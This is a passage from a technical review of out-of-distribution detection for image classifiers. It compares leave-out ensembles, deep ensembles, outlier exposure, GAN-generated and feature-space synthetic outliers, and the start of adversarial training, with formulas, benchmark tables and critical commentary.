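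Ensembles also classify better. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. However, five members need five times the training, storage and computation per picture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which gives each member a random sample of the training set containing about 63% of the distinct examples. This made the results worse, so it is not obvious that withholding data from the members helps.

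### Giving each member its own unknown classes

The leave-out ensemble withholds whole classes, but it still uses their pictures. The procedure of Vyas and colleagues has four steps:

1. Divide the training classes at random into K groups of equal size.
2. Train one classifier for each group. Pictures from that group serve as OOD examples, and all other pictures keep their labels.
3. After each pass through the data, test the classifier on a small validation set of outliers from outside the training data. Keep the version that detects them best, as long as its accuracy is within two percentage points of the best so far.
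4. Run each test picture through all K classifiers and average their scores.

With CIFAR-100 and K = 5, each member learns to classify 80 classes and to make less confident predictions on the other 20. Each class is among the 20 for exactly one member, and the other four members learn to classify it.

Each member trains with the usual cross-entropy loss on its ID pictures, plus a margin entropy loss:

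β · max(m + H_ID − H_OOD, 0)

Here H_ID and H_OOD are the average entropies of the member's predictions on ID and OOD pictures, m is the margin and β is a weight. Vyas and colleagues set m to 0.4. If the average entropies are 0.2 and 0.5, the second factor is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so training pushes the two averages further apart. If H_OOD rises to 0.6 while H_ID stays at 0.2, the gap equals the margin and the penalty is zero.

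The penalty stops there because Vyas and colleagues found that maximising the entropy of OOD pictures without a limit led to overfitting. The margin is quite easy to meet, however. With 80 classes the entropy can reach 4.38, and a prediction with an entropy of 0.6 can have a top probability of about 0.92. A member can therefore satisfy the loss while classifying left-out pictures fairly confidently, if it is even more confident about its own classes. The loss also compares averages, so a few left-out pictures with very high entropy can make up for others with almost none.

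### Scoring a picture

For each member, the score is the largest softmax probability minus the entropy. A confident prediction raises the first term and lowers the second, so both favour accepting the input. Vyas and colleagues borrow two steps from ODIN. They divide the logits by a temperature of 1,000 and, before scoring, change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.

For every in-distribution picture, one member of the ensemble has been trained to treat the picture's class as OOD, which lowers the average score. Consider an ensemble of five trained on CIFAR-10, so that each member has eight of the ten classes, and leave out the temperature and the nudge. For a picture of an airplane, suppose four members give airplane a probability of 0.93 and each of their other seven classes 0.01. Their entropy is 0.39, so each has a score of 0.93 − 0.39 = 0.54. The fifth member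 has no airplane class and spreads its probability evenly over its eight classes. Its entropy is 2.08 and its score is 0.125 − 2.08, or about −1.95. The average score over all five is 0.04.

If every member gives one class a probability of 0.5 for an OOD picture and divides the rest evenly, each member's entropy is 1.67 and the average score is −1.17. A threshold such as −0.5 then separates this picture from the airplane. But the gap between the scores can be small even though four members are confident about the airplane. If all five members gave the OOD picture a top probability of 0.8, its score would be −0.09, only slightly below the airplane's.

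Using more groups reduces this handicap because a larger share of the members is then trained on each class. With the same individual scores, the airplane's average would be 0.42 if 19 of 20 members had been trained on its class, and −0.29 if only two of three had.

To choose a class, the system averages the members' softmax probabilities, counting a class as zero for any member that lacks it. Airplane averages 0.74 and no other class averages more than about 0.03, so the system still chooses airplane even though the fifth member lacks that class.

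### The results of 2018

Vyas and colleagues compared five-member ensembles with ODIN's published results on a single network. The table gives FPR95 in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD set | DenseNet, ODIN | DenseNet, leave-out | WideResNet, ODIN | WideResNet, leave-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 17.3 | 8.3 | 43.9 | 9.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 44.3 | 20.5 | 55.9 | 24.5 |
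| LSUN, cropped | 17.6 | 14.7 | 39.6 | 14.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 44.0 | 16.2 | 56.5 | 16.5 |
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | 79.7 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2 | 38.5 | 1.0 | 98.3 |

These were very good results on photographs for 2018. On resized Tiny ImageNet, the ensemble accepted less than half the share of outliers that ODIN did. When trained on CIFAR-10, it also beat ODIN on all the photographic sets.

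Classification accuracy changed little. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet ensemble had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 4.5% for one ordinary DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.9% and 22.3%. With WideResNet on CIFAR-100, five networks had an error rate of 20.4%, and a single, somewhat deeper one had 20.5%. People who train five networks would normally hope for a larger gain in accuracy.

### Which parts of the method matter

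Vyas and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time, using DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with iSUN scenes as the OOD set. They also used iSUN as the validation set for tuning the method, so the absolute figures probably overstate its performance, but the comparisons are still useful.

| Variation | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method: 5 random groups, margin loss, pixel nudge | 22.95 |
| 3 groups | 32.37 |
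| 10 groups | 28.71 |
| 20 groups | 23.85 |
| Groups balanced by meaning | 40.16 |
| One extra "unknown" label in place of the margin loss | 84.09 |
| No pixel nudge | 53.51 |

Three groups do worse than five, as we would expect from the airplane example, but ten and twenty do not improve on five. Increasing K, the number of groups, adds members to the ensemble but leaves out fewer classes for each, so a member of a twenty-group ensemble has only five unknown classes to learn from. We can't tell from this experiment how these two effects trade off, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

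More surprisingly, semantic groups raised FPR95 from 23% to 40%, even though they gave members harder OOD examples to train on. Vyas and colleagues formed these groups by sorting the classes into related clusters and then dividing each cluster among the five groups. CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree, for example, so a member might learn four of them and treat the fifth as OOD. Perhaps members that know something from every cluster learn only fine distinctions within clusters, which aren't needed to reject an image as different as a street scene. Random groups sometimes remove most of a cluster, so they may provide examples that are more broadly unfamiliar.

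Replacing the margin loss with an added "unknown" label lowered AUROC from 95.7% to 69.0% and classification accuracy from 80.0% to 54.2%. The score may explain part of this failure, because if a confident "unknown" counts as a confident prediction, it raises the score of the pictures that the system should reject. Replacing the margin loss with a term that rewards higher OOD entropy without limit lowered AUROC and accuracy less, to 88.3% and 73.0%.

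Without the pixel nudge, the ensemble accepts 53.5% of iSUN pictures. ODIN, which has its own nudge, accepts about 44% of the pictures in the resized sets in the results above. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but it suggests that leaving out classes would not have beaten ODIN without the nudge, which the ensemble method takes from ODIN.

The entropy term in the score contributes almost nothing to detection. With the temperature T at 1,000, the largest probability alone gives an FPR95 of 22.71%, slightly better than the combined score. When T is large, the largest probability differs from an even share by an amount proportional to 1/T, but the entropy differs from its maximum by an amount proportional to 1/T². At T = 1,000 the entropy is therefore nearly constant, so the largest probability determines the ranking.

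### Noise, luck and borrowed outliers

On uniform noise, the WideResNet ensemble accepts 99.9% of the images at the FPR95 threshold, whereas random guessing would accept 95%. Its AUROC is 83.4%, so it still ranks most ID pictures above the noise. The noise images apparently have similar scores, just high enough to pass. A stricter threshold would catch many of them but also reject more ID pictures.

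The training data helps explain the failure. Each member learns to be uncertain about its left-out classes, which contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things. The margin loss does not constrain the scores of images that resemble neither the known classes nor the left-out ones, so those scores depend largely on chance.

The variation between random partitions supports this reading. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, Vyas and colleagues report average FPR95 values of 48% and 67% on the two kinds of noise over five partitions, with standard deviations of 47 and 44 points. Ensembles trained on some partitions therefore reject nearly all the noise while others accept nearly all of it, and someone who trains a single ensemble cannot know in advance which kind it will be.

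The random choice of how to partition the classes matters less on photographs, but it does affect the headline result. The 20.5% for DenseNet on resized Tiny ImageNet comes from one partition. The average over five partitions is 26.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is still far better than ODIN's 44.3%.

A more serious qualification is that the method uses real outliers, from iSUN, to set its hyperparameters and, after every pass through the data, to decide which version of each network to keep. "Self-supervised" in the paper's title refers to the left-out classes, which supply OOD examples without extra data. Both iSUN and the resized LSUN set, on which the ensemble does so well, consist of scenes shrunk to CIFAR's size. The comparison is fair to ODIN, whose developers tuned it on images from each test set, but it doesn't show how the leave-out ensemble would perform for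 a user with no outliers.

The leave-out ensemble did worse in an independent test. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) ran public code for the method on more OOD sets, again with iSUN for validation. With DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC on SVHN's house numbers was 75.8% and FPR95 was 93.3%, close to the 95% that guessing would give. WideResNet did about equally badly on SVHN, but in this run it rejected all the noise.

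They also found that every picture in the widely used cropped test sets had a black frame two pixels wide, which a detector might pick up instead of the content. When they removed the frames from the LSUN pictures, the DenseNet ensemble's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 16.3% to 44.5%. The frames probably account for some of the success on cropped pictures in 2018.

### Would five ordinary classifiers do as well?

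Vyas and colleagues compare their ensemble of five networks with ODIN, which uses one. Their tables don't include an ensemble of five ordinary classifiers trained on all the classes and scored the same way. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from leaving out classes and how much from averaging five networks.

The nearest substitute comes from Techapanurak and colleagues, who trained five networks on all the classes and averaged their confidence scores. Each network classifies a picture by the angle between the picture's features and a learned direction for each class. Its confidence score is the cosine of the smallest angle. The table gives AUROC in percent for DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

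| OOD set | Leave-out ensemble | Five cosine networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 75.8 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, cropped, without frames | 90.8 | 96.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 96.3 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3 | 97.4 |

The ensemble trained on all classes does better on four of these six sets, without using any outliers for tuning. The leave-out ensemble does better on STL-10, perhaps because the unfamiliar animals and vehicles there are much like the left-out classes used in its training. But it also does better on MNIST, which is nothing like those classes. The comparison shows that good detection doesn't require leaving out classes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so, because the two ensembles also differ in their output layers and scores.

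Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on the idea that ordinary ensembles help because disagreement among their members reveals unfamiliar inputs. If that idea is right, members trained on different classes should be especially useful, since they are bound to disagree.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) confirmed that ensemble members disagree more on data from a different source than on ordinary test data. When they compared pictures on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the difference almost vanished. Disagreement rose because each member had become less certain, so it added little information beyond a single member's uncertainty.

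The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Averaging the members' predictions gives a score lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, so disagreement, measured as this variance, equals the improvement from averaging. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, picture by picture, with the improvement from using one larger network. When an ensemble of four small networks and a single large network had equal overall quality, the two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 0.76 on a newly collected version of the test set. Disagreement is therefore mostly high on pictures where a larger network would also do better.

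Abe and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" in a wider sense than most work on detection does. Their data are mainly new or corrupted pictures of the training classes, so their results aren't direct evidence about pictures of unknown classes.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) fill that gap in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, including other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, and medical images. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so it keeps the logits' overall level, which softmax discards.

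| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Entropy | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| Energy | 47.7 | 43.4 |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | not applicable | 78.8 |

Disagreement among five networks detects OOD pictures less well than the entropy of one. Given the split of entropy described earlier, members can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and these networks tend to be individually uncertain about OOD pictures. If every member spreads its probability evenly, they agree perfectly and the mutual information is zero. Disagreement therefore misses the pictures that ordinary uncertainty catches. It was the best score only on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because a ResNet was confidently wrong about them.

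Xia and Bouganis offer a simpler explanation of why ensembles work. The members make somewhat different mistakes as detectors, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. Diversity among the members still matters in this explanation, but it need not be larger on OOD pictures. The explanation also fits the leave-out ensemble, which averages the members' confidence and never measures their disagreement.

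Plain averaging probably doesn't explain all of Vyas and colleagues' 2018 improvement over ODIN. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, going from one network to five lowers FPR95 by three to four points for any given score, while Vyas and colleagues' lead over ODIN on resized Tiny ImageNet, averaged over partitions, is about 18 points. The datasets and scores differ, but the gap is large enough that training on left-out classes probably did help with photographs. It is unknown how much it helped, or whether one network trained with a few classes left out would have achieved most of the same benefit.

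In the same table, changing the score helps more than training four extra networks. One network scored with energy has an FPR95 of 47.7%, compared with 58.0% for five networks scored with entropy.

### Cheaper ensembles

Computation is the other obstacle. With the pixel nudge, a leave-out ensemble of five needs ten forward passes and five backward passes per picture, while MSP needs one forward pass. Vyas and colleagues recommend three members when time is short, and suggest that members could share most of their layers and separate only near the output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one small network to imitate the ensemble.

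Several methods already imitate an ensemble within one network. Abe and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble (whose members share most of their weights) and MIMO (which trains several subnetworks inside one network). On shifted images of known classes, none did better than expected of an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the original test data. This gives little support to the idea that sharing weights preserves some special benefit of ensembles, though the methods may still be worth using if they raise accuracy with little extra computation.

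More recently, *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines several detectors on one trained network. The method extracts a picture's features once, computes several post-hoc scores from them and multiplies the scores together. The theoretical argument for this is weak because it shows only that multiplication widens the gap between average ID and OOD scores, under an assumption about how the scores vary together. Multiplying a single score by ten also widens that gap, without changing which pictures rank higher. The experiments are more persuasive. With a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the combined score reached an average FPR95 of 27.57%, about six points better than the best competing method, without a second network or retraining.

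## Training on generated or collected outliers

The leave-out ensemble takes its unfamiliar examples from classes already in the training set. Lee and colleagues instead add unfamiliar pictures to the training data. They argue that a network becomes uncertain about unfamiliar inputs only if it trains on examples of them, known as outliers. The method needs a loss that rewards uncertainty on outliers, as well as a source of outliers, which is the focus of much of the later work.

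### A loss that rewards uncertainty

The confidence loss of Lee and colleagues adds one term to the usual cross-entropy:

L = E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P)]

The first average is over labelled ID pictures and the second is over outliers, which need no labels. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities P are from uniform:

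KL(U ‖ P) = Σ (1/K) · log[(1/K) / P_k]

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. The favoured class contributes 0.1 · log(0.1/0.91), or −0.22, to the divergence. The other nine contribute 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) each, or 2.07 together. The total is about 1.85 nats, using natural logarithms. A uniform output would have a divergence of zero.

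Almost all of the penalty comes from the classes to which the network assigns very low probability. If it assigns 0.46 to each of two classes and 0.01 to each of the other eight, the divergence is still 1.54. The network should spread its probability across all the classes for an outlier, but between only two for a picture that might be a cat or a dog.

The loss also works well on outliers that start with very high confidence. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is P_k − 1/K. With K = 10, the derivative for the largest logit is 0.81 at a confidence of 0.91 and approaches 0.9 as confidence rises, so training keeps pushing that logit down. If we rewarded entropy directly, the derivative would approach zero as the network approached certainty.

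### Why outliers near the classes should help most

No collection of outliers can cover every input a classifier might receive, so Lee and colleagues argue for using outliers just outside the training classes. They illustrate this with two classes of points inside a square that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction. A small network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square remained overconfident near the classes. When they instead placed the 100 outliers in a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the trained network was confident only around the two classes. It was uncertain even in the outer region, which contained no outliers.

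The smaller square has 16% of the area, so the same number of outliers covers it about six times as densely. Lee and colleagues expect that the large square would also have worked with enough outliers. But a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a space with that many dimensions is too large to fill with outliers. The method depends on uncertainty spreading outwards from the edge of the classes. This happened in the plane, but the loss doesn't constrain the network's output in regions without outliers.

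### When the network learns the wrong lesson

Before generating any outliers, Lee and colleagues tried the loss with existing datasets. They trained VGGNets on SVHN with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, and vice versa. The table gives the percentage of OOD pictures detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID pictures. This percentage equals 100 minus FPR95.

| Training set and outliers | OOD test set | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss |
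|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as outliers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, with SVHN as outliers | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 |

The SVHN classifier detects nearly all outliers, including those from datasets it never trained on. The CIFAR-10 classifier detects 99.8% of house numbers but fewer Tiny ImageNet pictures than before. It can achieve a low loss by recognising house numbers and giving low confidence only to them, which doesn't help it detect photographs of unfamiliar objects. CIFAR-10 pictures are far more varied, so a network trained to separate them from digits apparently learns to give low confidence to photographs in general.

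This is the most instructive result in the paper, although the network was weak. It was about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, and even with the ordinary loss its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was worse than guessing, at 39.6%. The confidence loss lowered the AUROC to 31.8%.

Adding an eleventh class for outliers worked even less well. The network put 99.6% of SVHN pictures in the new class at the same threshold but detected none of the Tiny ImageNet or LSUN pictures. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An extra class lets the network learn what SVHN's house numbers look like without becoming less confident about its other classes.

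### Generating outliers with a GAN

To obtain outliers near the training classes, Lee and colleagues train three networks together. A generator G turns random numbers into pictures, a discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture comes from the training set, and the classifier assigns classes. The joint objective is

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β · E_G[KL(U ‖ P)] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

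where E_G is an average over generated pictures. The cross-entropy term trains the classifier on real, labelled pictures. The KL term is the confidence loss with generated pictures as outliers, and both the classifier and the generator reduce it. The classifier does so by becoming less certain about these pictures, and the generator by producing pictures about which the classifier is already uncertain. Since the classifier is confident about its own classes, this drives the generator away from them.

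The two terms containing D pull the generator back toward the training data. The discriminator increases them by telling real pictures from generated ones, and the generator decreases the last one by making its pictures look real. This pull should balance the opposing push at the edge of the training distribution, where pictures look plausible but don't clearly belong to any class. In a two-dimensional test, this GAN produced points around the border of the data, while an ordinary GAN produced points in the dense middle.

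Each round of training has three updates:

1. Update the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones.
2. Update the generator to fool the discriminator and to make the classifier's output more uniform.
3. Update the classifier to label real pictures correctly and to be uncertain about generated ones.

Lee and colleagues haven't shown that this procedure must converge. They argue that every update lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update raises it.

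The KL term also steers the generator away from images on which the classifier is wrongly confident, even though the classifier would learn most from those images. Some later methods look for them by perturbing outliers to raise the classifier's confidence.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless improved greatly on their own baseline. Joint training raised the share of LSUN pictures detected from 14.0% to 39.1% when the training set was CIFAR-10, and from 46.3% to 98.9% when it was SVHN. The joint method also avoided the Tiny ImageNet failure, detecting 35.0% of those pictures, compared with 9.9% after training with real SVHN outliers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.4%, slightly higher than before.

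Lee and colleagues chose β, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from each OOD set, so the method needed outliers for tuning, though not for training. Even with this tuning, a detection rate of 39.1% means an FPR95 of 60.9%. DeVries and Taylor's VGG13, trained with cropping, flipping and masking, had an FPR95 of 41.6% using plain MSP on a pooled set that included LSUN. The tests differ, but training an ordinary network better may have improved detection more than adding the GAN did.

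### Collecting outliers instead

A GAN is difficult to train, and the internet is full of pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced generated outliers with large collections of real ones. Their loss for a classifier is

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + λ · E_out[H(U; P)]

where H(U; P) = −Σ (1/K) log P_k is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution. Expanding the KL divergence gives H(U; P) = KL(U ‖ P) + log K. In the ten-class example, 1.85 becomes 4.15 and the minimum becomes 2.30 instead of zero. The added constant has no effect on the gradient, so with λ equal to β this is the loss of Lee and colleagues.

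Hendrycks and colleagues usually start with an ordinary trained classifier and fine-tune it on in-distribution images and outliers together, for ten epochs in most of the image experiments. For SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small images from the web. For larger images, they use ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text classifiers, sentences from Wikipedia.

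To keep the training outliers separate from the test data, they removed pictures that also appear in CIFAR from the web collection, and the standard thousand-class ImageNet from ImageNet-22K. They set λ using noise and corrupted ID pictures, such as ones with inverted colours or shuffled patches. They then evaluated one network on all the test sets without further tuning, a stricter procedure than that of Lee and colleagues or ODIN. However, the web collection probably still contains other photographs of the same objects as CIFAR's, so the network may have seen the subjects of the test pictures during training, though not the pictures themselves.

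The table gives the average AUROC in percent over all test sets.

| Training set | Outliers | MSP | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
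| Movie reviews | Wikipedia | 61.6 | 89.3 |

These gains came with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with outliers raised the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred fine-tuning because it needs less time and memory.

They also compared their outliers with those of the GAN, running Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings. Most of the GAN's benefit disappears without tuning for each test set. On CIFAR-10 the GAN raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the resulting network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

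Outlier Exposure also helps the confidence branch. Hendrycks and colleagues added a penalty for high confidence on outliers, which raised AUROC from 86.9% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 90.6% on Tiny ImageNet, where the branch had done slightly worse than MSP. This supports the view that training on ID data alone does little to determine the branch's confidence on OOD inputs.

### Which outliers work

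The gains from Outlier Exposure vary widely around the averages. The CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC on Gaussian noise rises from 64.7% to 95.7%, but training on thousands of varied outliers barely helps in near-OOD cases. The same classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rises only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and a scene classifier tested on 69 kinds of scene that it never learned improves from 61.5% to 63.1%.

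Other near-OOD results are much better. The CIFAR-10 classifier improves from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100, and the Tiny ImageNet classifier improves from 72.8% to 97.9% on other ImageNet classes. For Tiny ImageNet, the training outliers come from the same wider collection as the test images and probably include classes similar to the test classes. In theory, this kind of training teaches a network to distinguish its training data from one particular collection of outliers, so the results depend heavily on what that collection contains.

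Hendrycks and colleagues found that noisy copies of training pictures did not work as outliers, because the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, with outliers as the positive class. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 pictures hardly reduced performance.

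Lee and colleagues had found something similar when they added an optional term that rewards their GAN's generator for producing pictures that differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, the term raised the detection rate from 35.0% to 44.8% on Tiny ImageNet and from 39.1% to 49.1% on LSUN, but lowered it from 25.4% to 13.2% on SVHN.

The case for outliers close to the training data is weaker than the two-dimensional example suggests. Training with natural photographs as outliers teaches an SVHN classifier to reject emojis, which resemble neither the photographs nor house numbers. For text, however, making the outliers more like the training data helped considerably, since the network could otherwise learn superficial cues. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise. A good collection apparently needs variety and some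 difficult examples, but knowing which difficult examples will matter requires some idea of the inputs the classifier will receive.

### Outliers that exist only as features

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, object that real outliers are costly to collect and clean, and that whole pictures are hard to generate. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, creates outliers in the last layer of features, just before the logits:

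1. Keep recent feature vectors from each class, up to 1,000 per class.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with its own mean but a spread and shape common to all classes.
3. Draw 10,000 vectors from each Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
4. Pass the outlier through the final layer to obtain its logits.

These outliers lie fairly close to the class, because nearly all points in a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution are at a similar distance from the mean. With 512 dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 vectors is only about 12% further from the mean than a typical one, when distance is measured relative to the spread. VOS therefore comes close to producing the boundary outliers that Lee and colleagues wanted, provided the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

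The VOS loss uses the energy, E = −log Σ exp(z_k), instead of pushing outliers towards uniform probabilities. If all ten logits are 3 for one picture and −3 for another, both have uniform probabilities and therefore the same confidence loss, but their energies are −5.3 and 0.7. VOS trains a small logistic classifier on the energy, which pushes ID pictures towards low energy and outliers towards high energy.

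Du and colleagues mainly tested object detectors, which locate the objects in a picture and classify each one. They trained the detectors on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and used objects from another set, COCO, as OOD inputs.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (energy score of an ordinary detector) | 83.69 |
| GAN pictures | 83.67 |
| Blends of training pictures, better of two settings | 63.99 |
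| Training features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 |
| Gaussian noise in place of features | 85.98 |
| VOS | 88.70 |
| Real pictures (Outlier Exposure) | 90.18 |

Outliers that stay close to the training data give the worst results. A blend of two training images or a slightly altered feature vector can still look like a familiar object, and training the network to give it low confidence does harm. The GAN does no better than an ordinary detector with a good score. Even plain noise in feature space does better, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from learning a boundary around the familiar region, regardless of where the outliers lie beyond it. Real outliers still give the best results, by 1.5 points.

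On CIFAR-10 classification, VOS has an average FPR95 of 24.9% with WideResNet and 22.5% with DenseNet, compared with 33.0% and 27.4% for the energy score on ordinary networks. The improvement over MSP, which has about 50% on both, is much larger.

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that features are Gaussian. Its method, NPOS, measures how far each training feature is from its k-th nearest neighbour and selects the most isolated features as the boundary. It draws several random points around each one, keeps the point furthest from its neighbours, and trains a small network to separate these points from real features. Another loss pulls the features of each class towards a common direction, which makes the empty space between classes easier to find.

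Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on pictures and captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8% on four OOD sets, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for MSP after ordinary fine-tuning. On the same ordinarily fine-tuned network, the energy score had 19.3% and a nearest-neighbour score had 17.9%, so VOS gained almost nothing over a good post-hoc score in this test. The NPOS result is impressive, but NPOS also changes the classification loss, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the outliers.

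### Mixing classes, and later designs

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes outliers by mixing the features of two pictures from different classes. It relies on neural collapse, which often appears late in training. In neural collapse, the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean, and the class means lie at equal distances from a common centre, with equal angles between them.

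If that distance is m and there are C classes, a mixture with weights a and 1 − a has a squared distance from the centre of

m² · [1 − 2a(1 − a) · C/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and equal weights, the mixture lies at two thirds of the usual distance from the centre, and with a = 0.9 it lies at 89%. Mixtures are always closer to the centre than the class means, so BootOOD treats a short distance as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. An extra output, which the system discards after training, assigns outliers to four target distances shorter than the usual one. A further penalty applies to outliers that point in the direction of any class. The classifier's own loss still uses only real pictures, to try to preserve accuracy.

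The published algorithm rescales each mixture to length one before passing it to the extra output, which removes the difference in length that motivates the design. It also chooses the target distance at random.

Wang and colleagues tested BootOOD on near-OOD inputs using the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for a nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 83.1%, compared with 81.6% for a score that uses the largest logit. Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 95.2% to 95.1%, and rose on CIFAR-100, from 77.2% to 78.9%. The improvements are modest, and LogitNorm does about as well on CIFAR-10 without any outliers.

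BootOOD also uses a different score for each dataset: the length of the feature vector for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and MSP for a set of 200 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100, feature length has an AUROC of 43.1%, which is below chance, even though the method is designed to separate inputs by length. Removing the losses on distance reduces AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, more than removing any other component, so these losses help, but probably not for the reason given.

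In 2026, researchers continued to look for better places to put synthetic outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) moves features in directions where the training data varies little. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) finds outliers that have little support in the training data but still have a recognisable meaning. It uses optimal transport, which compares two distributions by how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains a policy to search for outliers among graphs.

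*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) uses collected outliers in training for medical images, where some diseases have very few examples. Anudeep and Sundaresan warn that ordinary Outlier Exposure can divert a network's capacity from these rare classes, which the network already tends to confuse with OOD inputs. MARVEL therefore trains a separate outlier expert only to distinguish in-distribution images from outliers. They report average FPR95 reductions of 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue images relative to earlier methods. The outlier expert accounts for only part of this improvement, because MARVEL also uses a new type of classifier and separate experts for common and rare diseases.

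## Training against worst-case inputs

Training on outliers lowers a network's confidence on pictures like those outliers, but a change too small to see can raise it again. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Outlier Exposure and tested it on SVHN's house numbers, where its AUROC was 97.3%. When an attack program changed each colour value in the house numbers by up to 1% of its range, the AUROC fell to 0.0%, because the altered house numbers scored higher than practically every CIFAR-10 picture.

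Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training on the worst small change to each picture:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ; θ) ]

The inner maximization searches for the change δ that raises the loss L the most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed picture. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than ε. The pictures within this limit make up the "ball" of radius ε around x. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for a large network, so training uses the worst change found in a few dozen gradient steps.

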